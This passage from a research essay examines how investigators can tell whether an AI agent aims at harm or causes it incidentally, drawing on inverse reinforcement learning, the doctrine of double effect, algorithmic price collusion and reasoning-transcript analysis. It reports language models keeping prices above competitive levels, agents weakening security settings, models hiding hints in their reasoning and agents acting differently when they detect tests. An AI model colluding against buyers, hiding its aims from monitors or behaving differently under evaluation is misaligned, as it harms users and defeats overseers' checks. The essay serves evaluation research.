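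Skalse and Abate, in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), generalise this. For a given model of how agents choose, they group together rewards that even infinite data can't tell apart. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), work out which rewards are consistent with the behaviour of an agent that chooses partly at random. They show that observing the agent in sufficiently different environments, or at two levels of patience (how much it values later reward compared with immediate reward), helps narrow these down. In the garden, varying the agent's patience could help only if the time between crushing the plant and receiving the points differed between routes. If harm and reward always arrive together, the formula above holds at every moment and varying patience makes no difference.

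Most of these methods also assume that the agent is good at getting what it wants, but a robot in its first week may cross the flowers only because it hasn't found the lawn. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that some methods can recover the preferences of an agent that is still learning under certain conditions, and that in other cases no such guarantee is possible.

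### Predicting what an agent will do somewhere new

An investigator who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict it, because the agent's choices also depend on what it believes. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how much past behaviour reveals about an agent's choices in a new environment. Their basic results rest on four assumptions:

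- The agent acts as if it has a model of what causes what.
- Its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct in the environment where people have observed it.
- It chooses whatever its model predicts will bring the most utility.
- The observer can see that utility and has data on the results of every decision.

In an example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. In training, A cures 40% of patients and B cures 60%. Doctors then consider using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts everybody's blood pressure at a level that only 40% of the training patients had. Two different models of the disease fit the training data perfectly. In one, A cures 20% of the new patients and B cures 80%, while in the other, A cures 80% and B cures 40%. The AI could have learned either model, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

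Among the 40% of training patients who already had the new blood pressure, all recovered with B and half with A. Nobody knows how the other 60% would respond at that level, so B might cure anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and A anywhere from 20% to 80%. These ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment. The ranges narrow as the share of training patients with the new level grows. If 90% had had it and recovered at the same rates, B would cure at least 90% of the new patients and A at most 55%, so the AI would certainly choose B.

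Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. The table shows the range for the AI's estimate of B's recovery rate minus A's. In the last two rows, the AI pursues its own idea of health, so the range is for that instead.

| What the observer can assume | Possible advantage of B over A |
|---|---|
| The AI's beliefs match the training data and it pursues recovery | −0.40 to 0.80 |
| Its beliefs match only approximately | −0.55 to 0.88 |
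| It counts at least 90% of recovered patients as healthy | −0.64 to 0.82 |
| The link between its idea of health and recovery is unknown | −1 to 1 |

The last two rows are closest to the problem in the garden, where the robot may be pursuing something that merely accompanied its points. A known correlation in training narrows the range, even if the observer doesn't know whether the correlation continues in the new environment. Seeing the agent in several environments narrows the range further. Without any known link, past behaviour gives no information about the choice.

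The same approach limits how much harm an agent can believe it causes. Suppose half of untreated patients survive and 80% of treated ones do. Then 20% of treated patients die, so the treatment kills somewhere between 0% and 20% of the patients who receive it. An AI that knows both survival rates could believe any figure in that range. (The formula printed in the paper gives a different range, but it can't be right, because it implies that when two treatments always work, using one instead of the other harms everybody.) The limits concern what the AI believes about harm, so they don't show whether it wants to cause any.

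### When separation is rare

In a more common case, the agent can occasionally get its reward without causing harm. Suppose a neighbour leaves a gate open on 1% of trips, and the robot can then reach the house faster without touching the flowers. The owner would have to record about 6,000 trips, on average, to collect 60 informative ones, which takes 500 hours at 12 trips an hour. To be 95% sure of getting 60, the owner should plan for about 7,400 trips. The 300 harmless trials needed to rule out crossing rates above 1% would take about 30,000 trips.

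The owner has to analyse the open-gate trips separately, because the two kinds of robot look almost the same in the totals. Suppose the gate is open on 60 of 6,000 trips. On those 60, an indifferent robot crosses the flowers 5% of the time, by mistake, and a robot that aims to crush plants crosses them 80% of the time. Both cross on all the remaining trips. In total, the indifferent robot crosses 5,943 times and the other 5,988 times.

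Small errors in the records can be worse than a small sample. Suppose the log wrongly lists the gate as open on 1% of the trips when it was shut. That adds about 59 false open-gate trips to the 60 real ones. The indifferent robot crossed the flowers on 3 of the real trips and all 59 of the false ones, so it appears to have crossed them on 52% of the trips when it had a better route. The owner should check every trip logged as open-gate by hand before concluding anything about motive.

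The rare trips may also be unusual in other ways. If the neighbour opens the gate only when it rains, wet ground could explain the robot's choice. The robot may also have seen an open gate too rarely in training to learn what it means, and so may stay in the flower bed out of habit. Asking the neighbour to open the gate on randomly chosen days is usually better than waiting for it to happen.

### Breaking the link in an artificial setting

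If the real garden can't have a gate, the owner might build a copy in a warehouse and add a lawn path there. The copy separates harm from reward, but the robot may treat it as a different task. For example, it may have learned to be careful only outdoors, or it may detect that the flowers are plastic.

A result from Bellot and colleagues applies here. If an agent knows that something about its environment has changed, and the observer knows which part changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, however much past behaviour is on record. This is because the agent could believe almost anything about what its actions now do. The same problem affects inferences from the warehouse back to the garden. The agent becomes more predictable if it can learn about the new setting and the observer knows what it has learned.

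Deception researchers face a similar problem. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that investigators are often unsure of both an agent's goals and its beliefs, so many explanations can fit its behaviour. For example, a robot that drives over plastic flowers may want to crush flowers, or it may dislike crushing real ones and know that these are plastic.

An agent's goal is also harder to identify when the agent reacts to being tested. Methods for inferring goals generally assume that an agent behaves the same way however people collect the data. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this assumption fails when an agent can detect an evaluation and the tester has only a limited number of interactions with it. Behaviour alone may then not be enough to identify the goal, even where it would be enough for an agent that ignored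 the tester.

The owner can check for some of these effects by first building the copy without the lawn path, so that harm and reward go together as they do at home. If the robot chooses different routes in the copy, the warehouse itself is changing its behaviour. If it chooses the same routes, the owner can add the lawn path and see what the robot does. It also helps to change the setting in small steps, for example by putting plastic flowers in the real garden and real flowers in the warehouse. These checks can't rule out that the lawn path itself reveals the test, since the robot has never seen one at home.

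A contest is harder to imitate, because separating the rival's loss from the robot's reward turns it into a different game. The owner could give each robot its own supply of parcels and add a button that delays the rival but earns nothing. If a robot gives up time to press the button, it apparently wants the rival to do badly, at least in the new game. If it doesn't press the button, it may still want the rival to do badly when the two compete, because competing might create that desire.

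### Intending the means without the harm

Moral philosophers face a version of this problem in the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is sometimes permissible to cause a harm as a side effect when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. To apply the doctrine, they need to distinguish what someone intends as a means from what merely comes with it, which is difficult when the two are inseparable.

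In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) describes explorers trapped in a flooding cave because a fat man is stuck in its mouth. Suppose they blow him up with a stick of dynamite and then say they intended only to blast him out of the way, not to kill him. Foot thinks this is ridiculous, because the blast and the death are much too close to treat one as intended and the other as a side effect. But she admits that it is hard to say what counts as "close", a difficulty philosophers call the problem of closeness.

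Bennett makes the problem worse in *Morality and Consequences*. He proposes asking each bomber whether he would have been less likely to go ahead if he had believed that no civilians would die. The bomber must change his beliefs about the effects of the deaths but not about their causes. The terror bomber then stays at home because he expects enemy morale to hold, while the tactical bomber goes ahead because he still expects to destroy the factory.

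The terror bomber needs people to believe that the civilians are dead only until the war is over. His plan would have worked just as well if they came back to life afterwards, so by Bennett's test he intends their bodies to stop working for a while but doesn't intend their deaths. An arsonist likewise needs the building to be in ashes only until the insurer pays. Bennett considers these results absurd but can't find a way to avoid them.

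The robot that flattens a shrub needs it to lie flat for only a few seconds, so by the same reasoning it intends to flatten the shrub but not to kill it. The owner could test this by planting a shrub that springs back and seeing whether the robot is just as willing to drive through it. If every flattened shrub dies, the means (flattening) and the harm (death) are structurally correlated, and nothing the robot does in that garden can show which one it intends.

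Bennett also anticipated the owner's mistake about the hedge. Some people think the terror bomber is more hostile because he would try again if his victim survived. Bennett replies that the tactical bomber is just as resourceful, since he evades the defences and repairs his bomb-aiming equipment to stay on a path that leads to the same death. The two would act differently only if the victim survived the destruction of the factory, so the difference can't be observed when the death is certain. Foot has a similar pair of cases. A judge who frames an innocent man to satisfy a mob must find another way to kill him if he survives the hanging, whereas a driver who steers a runaway tram towards one man doesn't attack him if he escapes.

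### Replies to the problem of closeness

One reply, which Bennett credits to Gilbert Harman, is that people often don't distinguish the means from the harm. Someone who has never thought of blowing a man up without killing him can't intend the explosion without intending the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner said much the same about treating a collision and a death as a single variable. Bennett answers that the problem returns as soon as the distinction crosses the person's mind, even as a whim. Whether Harman's reply applies to an AI agent depends on whether its policy represents the two outcomes separately. We can't tell this from the agent's behaviour if the outcomes always occur together.

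Chappell (*What have I done?*, 2013) argues that the answer lies in our shared understanding of what counts as doing something. On this view, blowing a man to pieces counts as killing him, whatever the explorers tell themselves. This fits ordinary judgments about people, but it helps the robot's owner describe an action, not predict what the robot will do next.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, asks instead whether the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves its purpose, and whether they are harmed as a result. The harm itself doesn't have to be useful. The terror bomber uses the civilians in this way, but the tactical bomber doesn't. Similarly, the robot that flattens the shrub does so to get through, while the robot that drives over low flowers has no use for them. The owner can often check whether the robot flattened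 the shrub to get through, even when nobody can say whether it intends the shrub to die.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, object that Quinn's criterion covers too many cases. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date without Sam nearby, so he lies to get Sam to go to a coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam for his own purpose and Sam died as a result, but Jack was not aiming at anything like a death. Quinn could require the harm to come from exactly the feature of the victim's involvement that served the agent's purpose. But then the criterion would not cover the terror bomber either, because he only needed the civilians to seem dead. Deciding how exact the match must be raises the question of closeness again.

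According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no clear solution to this problem has emerged. It also describes research by Joshua Knobe finding that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Two investigators could therefore agree on everything a robot would do in every garden and still disagree about whether it intends to kill shrubs, because one of them disapproves more of killing shrubs.

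The law can avoid this problem. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of Intent Suitable for Algorithms*, explains that a court can find that an algorithm indirectly intended a side effect without identifying exactly what the algorithm was aiming at. The court needs to establish only that the aim was separate from the side effect and not its opposite. Ashton thinks algorithms are more likely to commit crimes as side effects than as aims, so courts may seldom have to identify the exact aim.

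### Flies or small dark specks

Jerry Fodor asked what a frog is aiming at when it catches a fly. Frogs also snap at small dark pellets. In a pond where nearly every small dark speck is a fly, a frog that aims at flies and a frog that aims at specks would eat the same things, so natural selection could have favoured either.

Throwing pellets is a kind of separating test, and it shows that a small dark speck is enough to make the frog snap. But it doesn't settle Fodor's question of whether the frog aims at flies or at specks. People on either side would expect the frog to snap, whether they think it mistook the pellet for a fly or hit the speck it was aiming at.

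The same question could arise about a robot that seeks out and drives over red flowers, including plastic ones. If it can tell afterwards that the plastic ones weren't alive, the owner can watch what it does next. It should stop driving over plastic flowers if its goal is to crush living plants, but carry on if its goal is to drive over red things. If it can never tell the difference, its later behaviour won't show which goal it has either.

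At that point there may be nothing more to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* suggests that many similar descriptions of a system's beliefs can make identical predictions in the situations we care about, and that there may be no fact about which is correct. This limits how specific a description can be, but it doesn't make all descriptions equally good. For example, "it wants parcels" predicts that the robot will ignore a red doormat beside its route, while "it wants red things" predicts that it won't.

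## What other evidence can show when no separating test exists

Suppose again that the flower bed surrounds the house, so the owner has no harmless route to offer the robot. The owner can still ask narrower questions about how the robot gets its reward, how it responds when earning each point kills more plants, what it believes about its score, and what its reasoning and internal activity show. Economists have the most experience with the first question, because they have argued for years about whether pricing algorithms collude.

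### Forcing a price cut

When two sellers keep prices high, the buyers' extra payments are the sellers' extra revenue, so no experiment can fully separate the harm from the reward. Economists instead test how the sellers keep prices high. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes a common distinction between "genuine" collusion, in which the sellers sustain high prices by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts, and "spurious" collusion, in which the sellers' algorithms have merely failed to learn that undercutting would be profitable.

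Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers, each run by a Q-learning algorithm, which keeps a table estimating the long-run profit from each price in each situation and updates one entry after every period. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices based only on the last price each seller had charged, which gave 225 possible situations. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions, nearly all of which continued until neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. The competitive price was about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.92. On average, the algorithms gained 85% of the extra profit that sellers would make under monopoly rather than competition.

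The researchers then forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The rival cut its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels, usually within 5 to 7 periods. The forced cut reduced the first algorithm's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases.

Two other results support the idea that punishment kept prices high. After a small forced cut, both algorithms cut further in the next period, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to their old level. Prices were also close to competitive levels when punishment couldn't work. Algorithms that valued the next period's profit at only 35% of the current period's gained 16% of the extra profit, and rounding to the nearest available price could account for 12%. Algorithms with no memory of past prices gained only slightly more than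 rounding would explain.

### Other explanations for the price war

A seller might lower its price just to keep its customers. In sessions where both algorithms charged 1.78, one was forced to cut its price to about 1.60, and the rival responded by cutting to about 1.54. Under the demand formula, the most profitable immediate response to 1.60 is about 1.53, so the rival did roughly what a seller defending its sales would do. After a smaller forced cut, to 1.74, the most profitable immediate response was about 1.59, but the rival still cut to about 1.54. That is lower than defending sales requires, though only by about one step on the algorithms' price list.

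The algorithms also cut their prices when no seller has cheated. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also follow price rises, which don't undercut anyone. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of algorithms in the same market, stopped their learning and repeated both tests. The rival lowered its price after a forced cut in 1,013 pairs and after a forced rise in 960.

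In 914 of the pairs, all 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same thing in 92% of their sessions, but took it as a sign that the algorithms had learned to restart cooperation. Training clearly helped, because trained pairs returned to their old prices in 99% of trials and took 5 periods on average, while pairs with random tables returned in only 70% of trials and took 14 periods.

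Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next matched algorithms that had trained with different partners. The average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13, on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. An algorithm with a general rule for punishing price cuts should have been able to apply it to a new partner. The researchers also played each algorithm against a rival scripted to keep its price high until it was undercut, then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the algorithms had undercut it.

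They also calculated whether cheating would have been profitable. The single-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as in the original study. But the best possible plan against the same partner would have raised an algorithm's long-run profit by 17.5% on average. They conclude that collusion survives "because deviation is never tried", which is the incomplete-learning explanation. In five pairs trained, as in the original study, until their strategies were stable, the average gain was still 10.4%.

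The 17.5% figure is a high standard because reaching it requires exact knowledge of the partner's strategy and a partner that never learns. Members of a human cartel might also miss such a plan. Still, the forced cut shows only that the algorithms' strategies make a simple price cut unprofitable, not that an algorithm lowers its price in order to bring its rival back into line. A guarantee test could check this by making the rival's return to the high price certain whatever the algorithm does. The test requires an algorithm that can take this guarantee into account, such as a language model rather than a fixed table.

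### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices in a similar market. They told each model to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion or retaliation. Pairs of models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, and a later version of the study found the same with OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2. After a rival set a low price, the models tended to keep their own prices low for several periods. This is consistent with punishment, but it is weaker evidence than the response to a forced price cut would be, because it comes from ordinary play, where earlier prices influence both sellers.

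*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) sets out a better test. In the middle of a session, the experimenters copy the market and both models, force a price cut in one copy and let both copies continue for up to six periods. The difference between the copies shows the effect of the cut. In the paper's two-seller markets, a seller that was only defending its sales would lower its price by 0.29 to 0.43 for each 1.00 of the rival's cut, so only a larger response counts as punishment.

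Results for one set-up may not apply to another. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studied a market where the cheaper seller gets all the customers. Models given the full price history, which set a price every period, could keep prices high when they played each other. Models given summaries of their own profits, which only occasionally updated a set of probabilities for choosing prices, moved towards competitive prices. The same study found near-maximum prices when both sellers used UCB, a simple learning rule that uses its own profits and ignores the rival's price. High prices therefore don't require a seller that detects cheating and responds to it.

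Even clear proof of punishment would show only that the sellers act to keep prices high. They could be doing so entirely for the profit, with no interest in whether this harms buyers.

### More or fewer plants per point

The price rule also works with two harmful routes, provided that the one that kills more plants earns fewer points.

Suppose the robot can cross the bed on the quick side of the house, where a round trip takes 4 minutes, or on the slow side, where it takes 5. The owner plants one side thickly, so each trip there crushes five plants, and the other thinly, so each trip crushes one. The table gives the points and crushed plants per hour, where v is again the value in points that the robot places on a crushed plant.

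| Planting | Quick side | Slow side | If the robot takes the quick side | If it takes the slow side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow side thick | 150 points, 15 plants | 120 points, 60 plants | v is at or below 0.67 | v is at or above 0.67 |
| Quick side thick | 150 points, 75 plants | 120 points, 12 plants | v is at or above −0.48 | v is at or below −0.48 |

In the first planting, a robot that takes the slow side gives up 30 points to crush 45 more plants, so it must value crushing each one at 0.67 points (30 ÷ 45) or more. If a robot takes the quick side under both plantings, its v is between −0.48 and 0.67. In the original garden, the owner could conclude only that v was above −10.

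Changing the whole bed at once is much less useful. If every trip crushes five plants whichever side the robot takes, it can still avoid harm only by staying in the depot. A robot that keeps delivering must have a v above −2, but its choices still can't show that it wants to crush plants.

The method also assumes that five crushed plants matter five times as much to the robot as one. A robot that wants to crush at least one plant per trip, but doesn't care about crushing more, would take the quick side under both plantings and look indifferent. Thick planting might also slow the wheels, so the owner should time the routes again after each change. A robot acting from habit might take the quick side whatever grows there. Making the other side quicker would reveal this.

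The same test applies to prices, because buyers' losses aren't a fixed multiple of sellers' gains. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, moving both prices from the competitive level to the monopoly level raises the sellers' combined profit by about 0.23 and leaves buyers worse off by about 0.39, by the standard formula for this type of demand. Raising prices above the monopoly level hurts both sides. If one company owned both products and raised their prices from the monopoly level of 1.925 to 1.97, its profit would fall by 0.003 and buyers would lose another 0.032. A company that did this knowingly would have to value each unit of the buyers' loss at at least about 0.09 units of profit.

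Calvano and colleagues' algorithms could choose prices up to 1.97, but they rarely set them as high as the monopoly price. This gives no sign that the algorithms valued the buyers' loss, but each one controlled only one of the two prices, so competition could have hidden it if they did. The method fails completely in the robots' contest for a fixed number of parcels, because nobody can vary the ratio of harm to reward there.

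### Changing what the robot believes about its score

If the owner can't change the garden, changing what the robot expects to earn may be enough. Suppose the owner tells the robot that it now loses 12 points for each crushed plant, and the robot understands. A delivery that crushes one plant should then lose 2 points overall, while staying in the depot loses none. A robot that crosses the bed for the points should stop. One that keeps crossing either values a crushed plant at more than 2 points or is acting for some reason other than the score.

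HarvestBench came close to this test when it told two models that their treatment of animals counted, and the models then spared nearly all the animals. But telling a model about a scoring rule usually also tells it something about what people want. A robot might stay in the depot because it expects to lose points or because it infers that its owner dislikes crushed plants. The owner can distinguish these reasons by changing either the penalty or what the robot is told about the owner's wishes, while keeping the other fixed.

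| What the robot learns | Works for points | Follows the owner's wishes | Strongly wants to crush plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants lose points, but the owner doesn't mind | Stays in the depot | Crosses | Crosses |
| Plants don't affect points, but the owner minds | Crosses | Stays in the depot | Crosses |

A robot acting from habit would also cross in both cases, so the last column doesn't prove a wish to crush plants.

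The announcement has to convince the robot, and R1's arithmetic test showed that one sentence may not be enough. Developers could instead train a language model further on many documents that describe the new scoring rule as an established fact. The model would then not depend on a line in its prompt that looks like an order. The extra training might also change what the model pursues, so the developers should train a second copy on similar documents that describe the real rule and compare the two.

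Since a model can state a rule without acting on it, the developers should also include a harmless rule in the same documents, such as two extra points for leaving the parcel on the left of the doorstep. If the robot starts leaving parcels on the left, it has probably accepted the new rules and is working for points. If it then keeps crossing the bed even though it would lose points under the new rules, the owner has reason to suspect that something other than points is involved. If it ignores the doorstep rule, it may not believe the documents or may not care about points, and the owner can't tell which from its choice of route.

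### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators are often tempted to treat it as an admission of intent. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used this written reasoning to sort harmful incidents. They studied agents that operate a computer through its screens and menus. They made small changes to everyday requests, keeping the requests realistic and harmless, and looked for unsafe actions the user hadn't wanted. Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, caused harm in up to 72.5% of the scenarios they built around the operating system.

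The researchers looked for deliberate harmful planning in the agents' reasoning to exclude simple errors, such as clicking Delete instead of Save. In their main example, a user asked for an account with restricted access, and the agent weakened the computer's security by changing its settings to allow password logins for everyone. The agent made this change deliberately, but only because it had misread the request as requiring it.

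The agent in this example intended to change the settings, but the weaker security may have been a side effect that it never considered. The sorting therefore helps an investigator decide whether better clicking would have prevented the damage, because it distinguishes planned actions from slips, but it doesn't distinguish pursued harm from incidental harm. To do that, the investigator has to check whether the agent's reasoning mentions the harm and, if so, what part the harm plays in the decision.

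| Reasoning before the robot crosses the bed | What it suggests, if it is accurate |
|---|---|
| "This way takes 4 minutes, so I'll go through the bed" | Incidental harm, perhaps unnoticed |
| "The plants will be crushed, but this way is quickest" | Incidental harm that the robot foresees |
| "If I flatten the shrub, I can get through" | Harm as a means |
| "This side is slower, but I can crush more plants" | Harm as an end |

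The condition "if it is accurate" matters because written reasoning can misrepresent what a model is doing. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and call such reasoning an imperfect proxy. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and colleagues planted hints in prompts and found that reasoning models mentioned using them less than 20% of the time.

Lee and Park compared the stated reasoning of nine language models with their pricing. They first checked whether the factors a model cited were the ones that statistically predicted its prices. GPT-5's reasoning matched its pricing best, yet it also kept prices above the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came closest to monopoly profits, had a weaker match than most models. But when Sonnet's reasoning expressed a cooperative attitude, its prices were consistent with that attitude. Accurate reasoning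 from a model therefore does not show that its behaviour is harmless, and a monitor that checks only for contradictions between reasoning and actions would miss a model that openly describes keeping prices high.

These results are preliminary, because the three-seller markets had only six runs per model and the measure of attitude was crude. It counted a price as cooperative only if it was higher than the rival's last price, so two sellers that both held the monopoly price for the whole session would have counted as neutral.

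Investigators can test whether a stated reason affects behaviour. Fish and colleagues reset their pricing sessions to an earlier point and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, taken from another session. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is good evidence that concern about price wars can raise prices, though it doesn't show that every model that mentions the concern is acting on it.

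A harmful aim stated in a robot's reasoning should usually change its owner's mind much more than the absence of one. Suppose a robot that wants to crush plants would say so in 20% of its reasoning transcripts, and an indifferent robot would say so by mistake in 1%. An owner who starts with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 69% after reading one transcript with such a statement, but lower it only to about 8% after reading one without. A hundred transcripts without the statement should reassure the owner less than a hundred independent pieces of evidence would, because a robot that has learned not to mention its aim will probably leave it out every time.

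### Expecting harm or aiming at it

Investigators can also examine the network's internal activity with a probe, a small program trained to recognise particular information there, such as whether plants are about to be crushed. A good probe could show that the robot foresees the damage, which its choice of route can't show. But the probe would give the same reading for a robot that foresees the damage and ignores it as for one that crosses the bed in order to cause it.

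The timing of a reading matters too. Karvonen and colleagues note that investigators often take readings after a model has acted, and that a representation of past deception could be very different from an intent to deceive. Similarly, activity that represents crushed plants after the robot has crossed the bed may only record what happened. Even a reading taken before the choice shows what the network represents without showing how that information affects the choice. When Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that read internal activity, the output almost always described both the behaviour and the feature of the prompt that might explain it, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

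To find out whether an expectation affects a robot's choice, the investigator has to change that expectation. In a garden where every route that earns points also crushes plants, it helps to suppress the robot's expectation of points and leave its expectation of crushed plants alone. A robot that is indifferent to the plants then has no reason to spend battery power on the trip, while a robot that wants to crush them still does. Suppressing the expectation of crushed plants would tell the investigator little, because a robot that wants both points and crushed plants would still take the same route for the points.

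This amounts to a separating test inside the robot, and it could work even when no such test is possible in the garden. But if points and crushed plants always came together in training, the network may never have learned to represent them separately. Suppressing one would then suppress both, and even a robot that wants to crush plants would stop. The investigator should therefore first check that the two kinds of activity can vary separately, for example by showing the robot pictures of deliveries without flowers and of crushed flowers without deliveries. Suppressing unrelated activity by the same amount would show whether the interference alone makes the robot stop.

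### Wording a conclusion

Suppose the owner has tried both plantings. The robot took the quick side every time, and when the owner made the other side quicker, it switched. Its reasoning mentioned only travel times. These results are evidence against a strong wish to crush plants, but they don't rule out a weak one, so the owner can't conclude that the robot doesn't want to crush plants. Reporting only that "we found no evidence that the robot wants to crush plants" would leave out what the tests showed, because that sentence would be just as true if the owner had run no tests.

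A better conclusion states what the robot did, which explanations that rules out, and which remain:

"The robot took the quickest route whether that route crushed 15 plants an hour or 75. It changed sides when the other side became quicker, so it was not just repeating a familiar route. If its interest in crushing plants grows with the number crushed, it values each one at no more than about 0.7 points. It may be indifferent, or it may slightly want to crush or spare plants. It may also want to crush at least one plant on each trip, which we could not test because every route crosses the bed. Its reasoning did not mention plants, but we give this little weight. We have not tested it in a garden where it can earn points without crushing anything, and it should not work unsupervised in one until somebody has tested it there."
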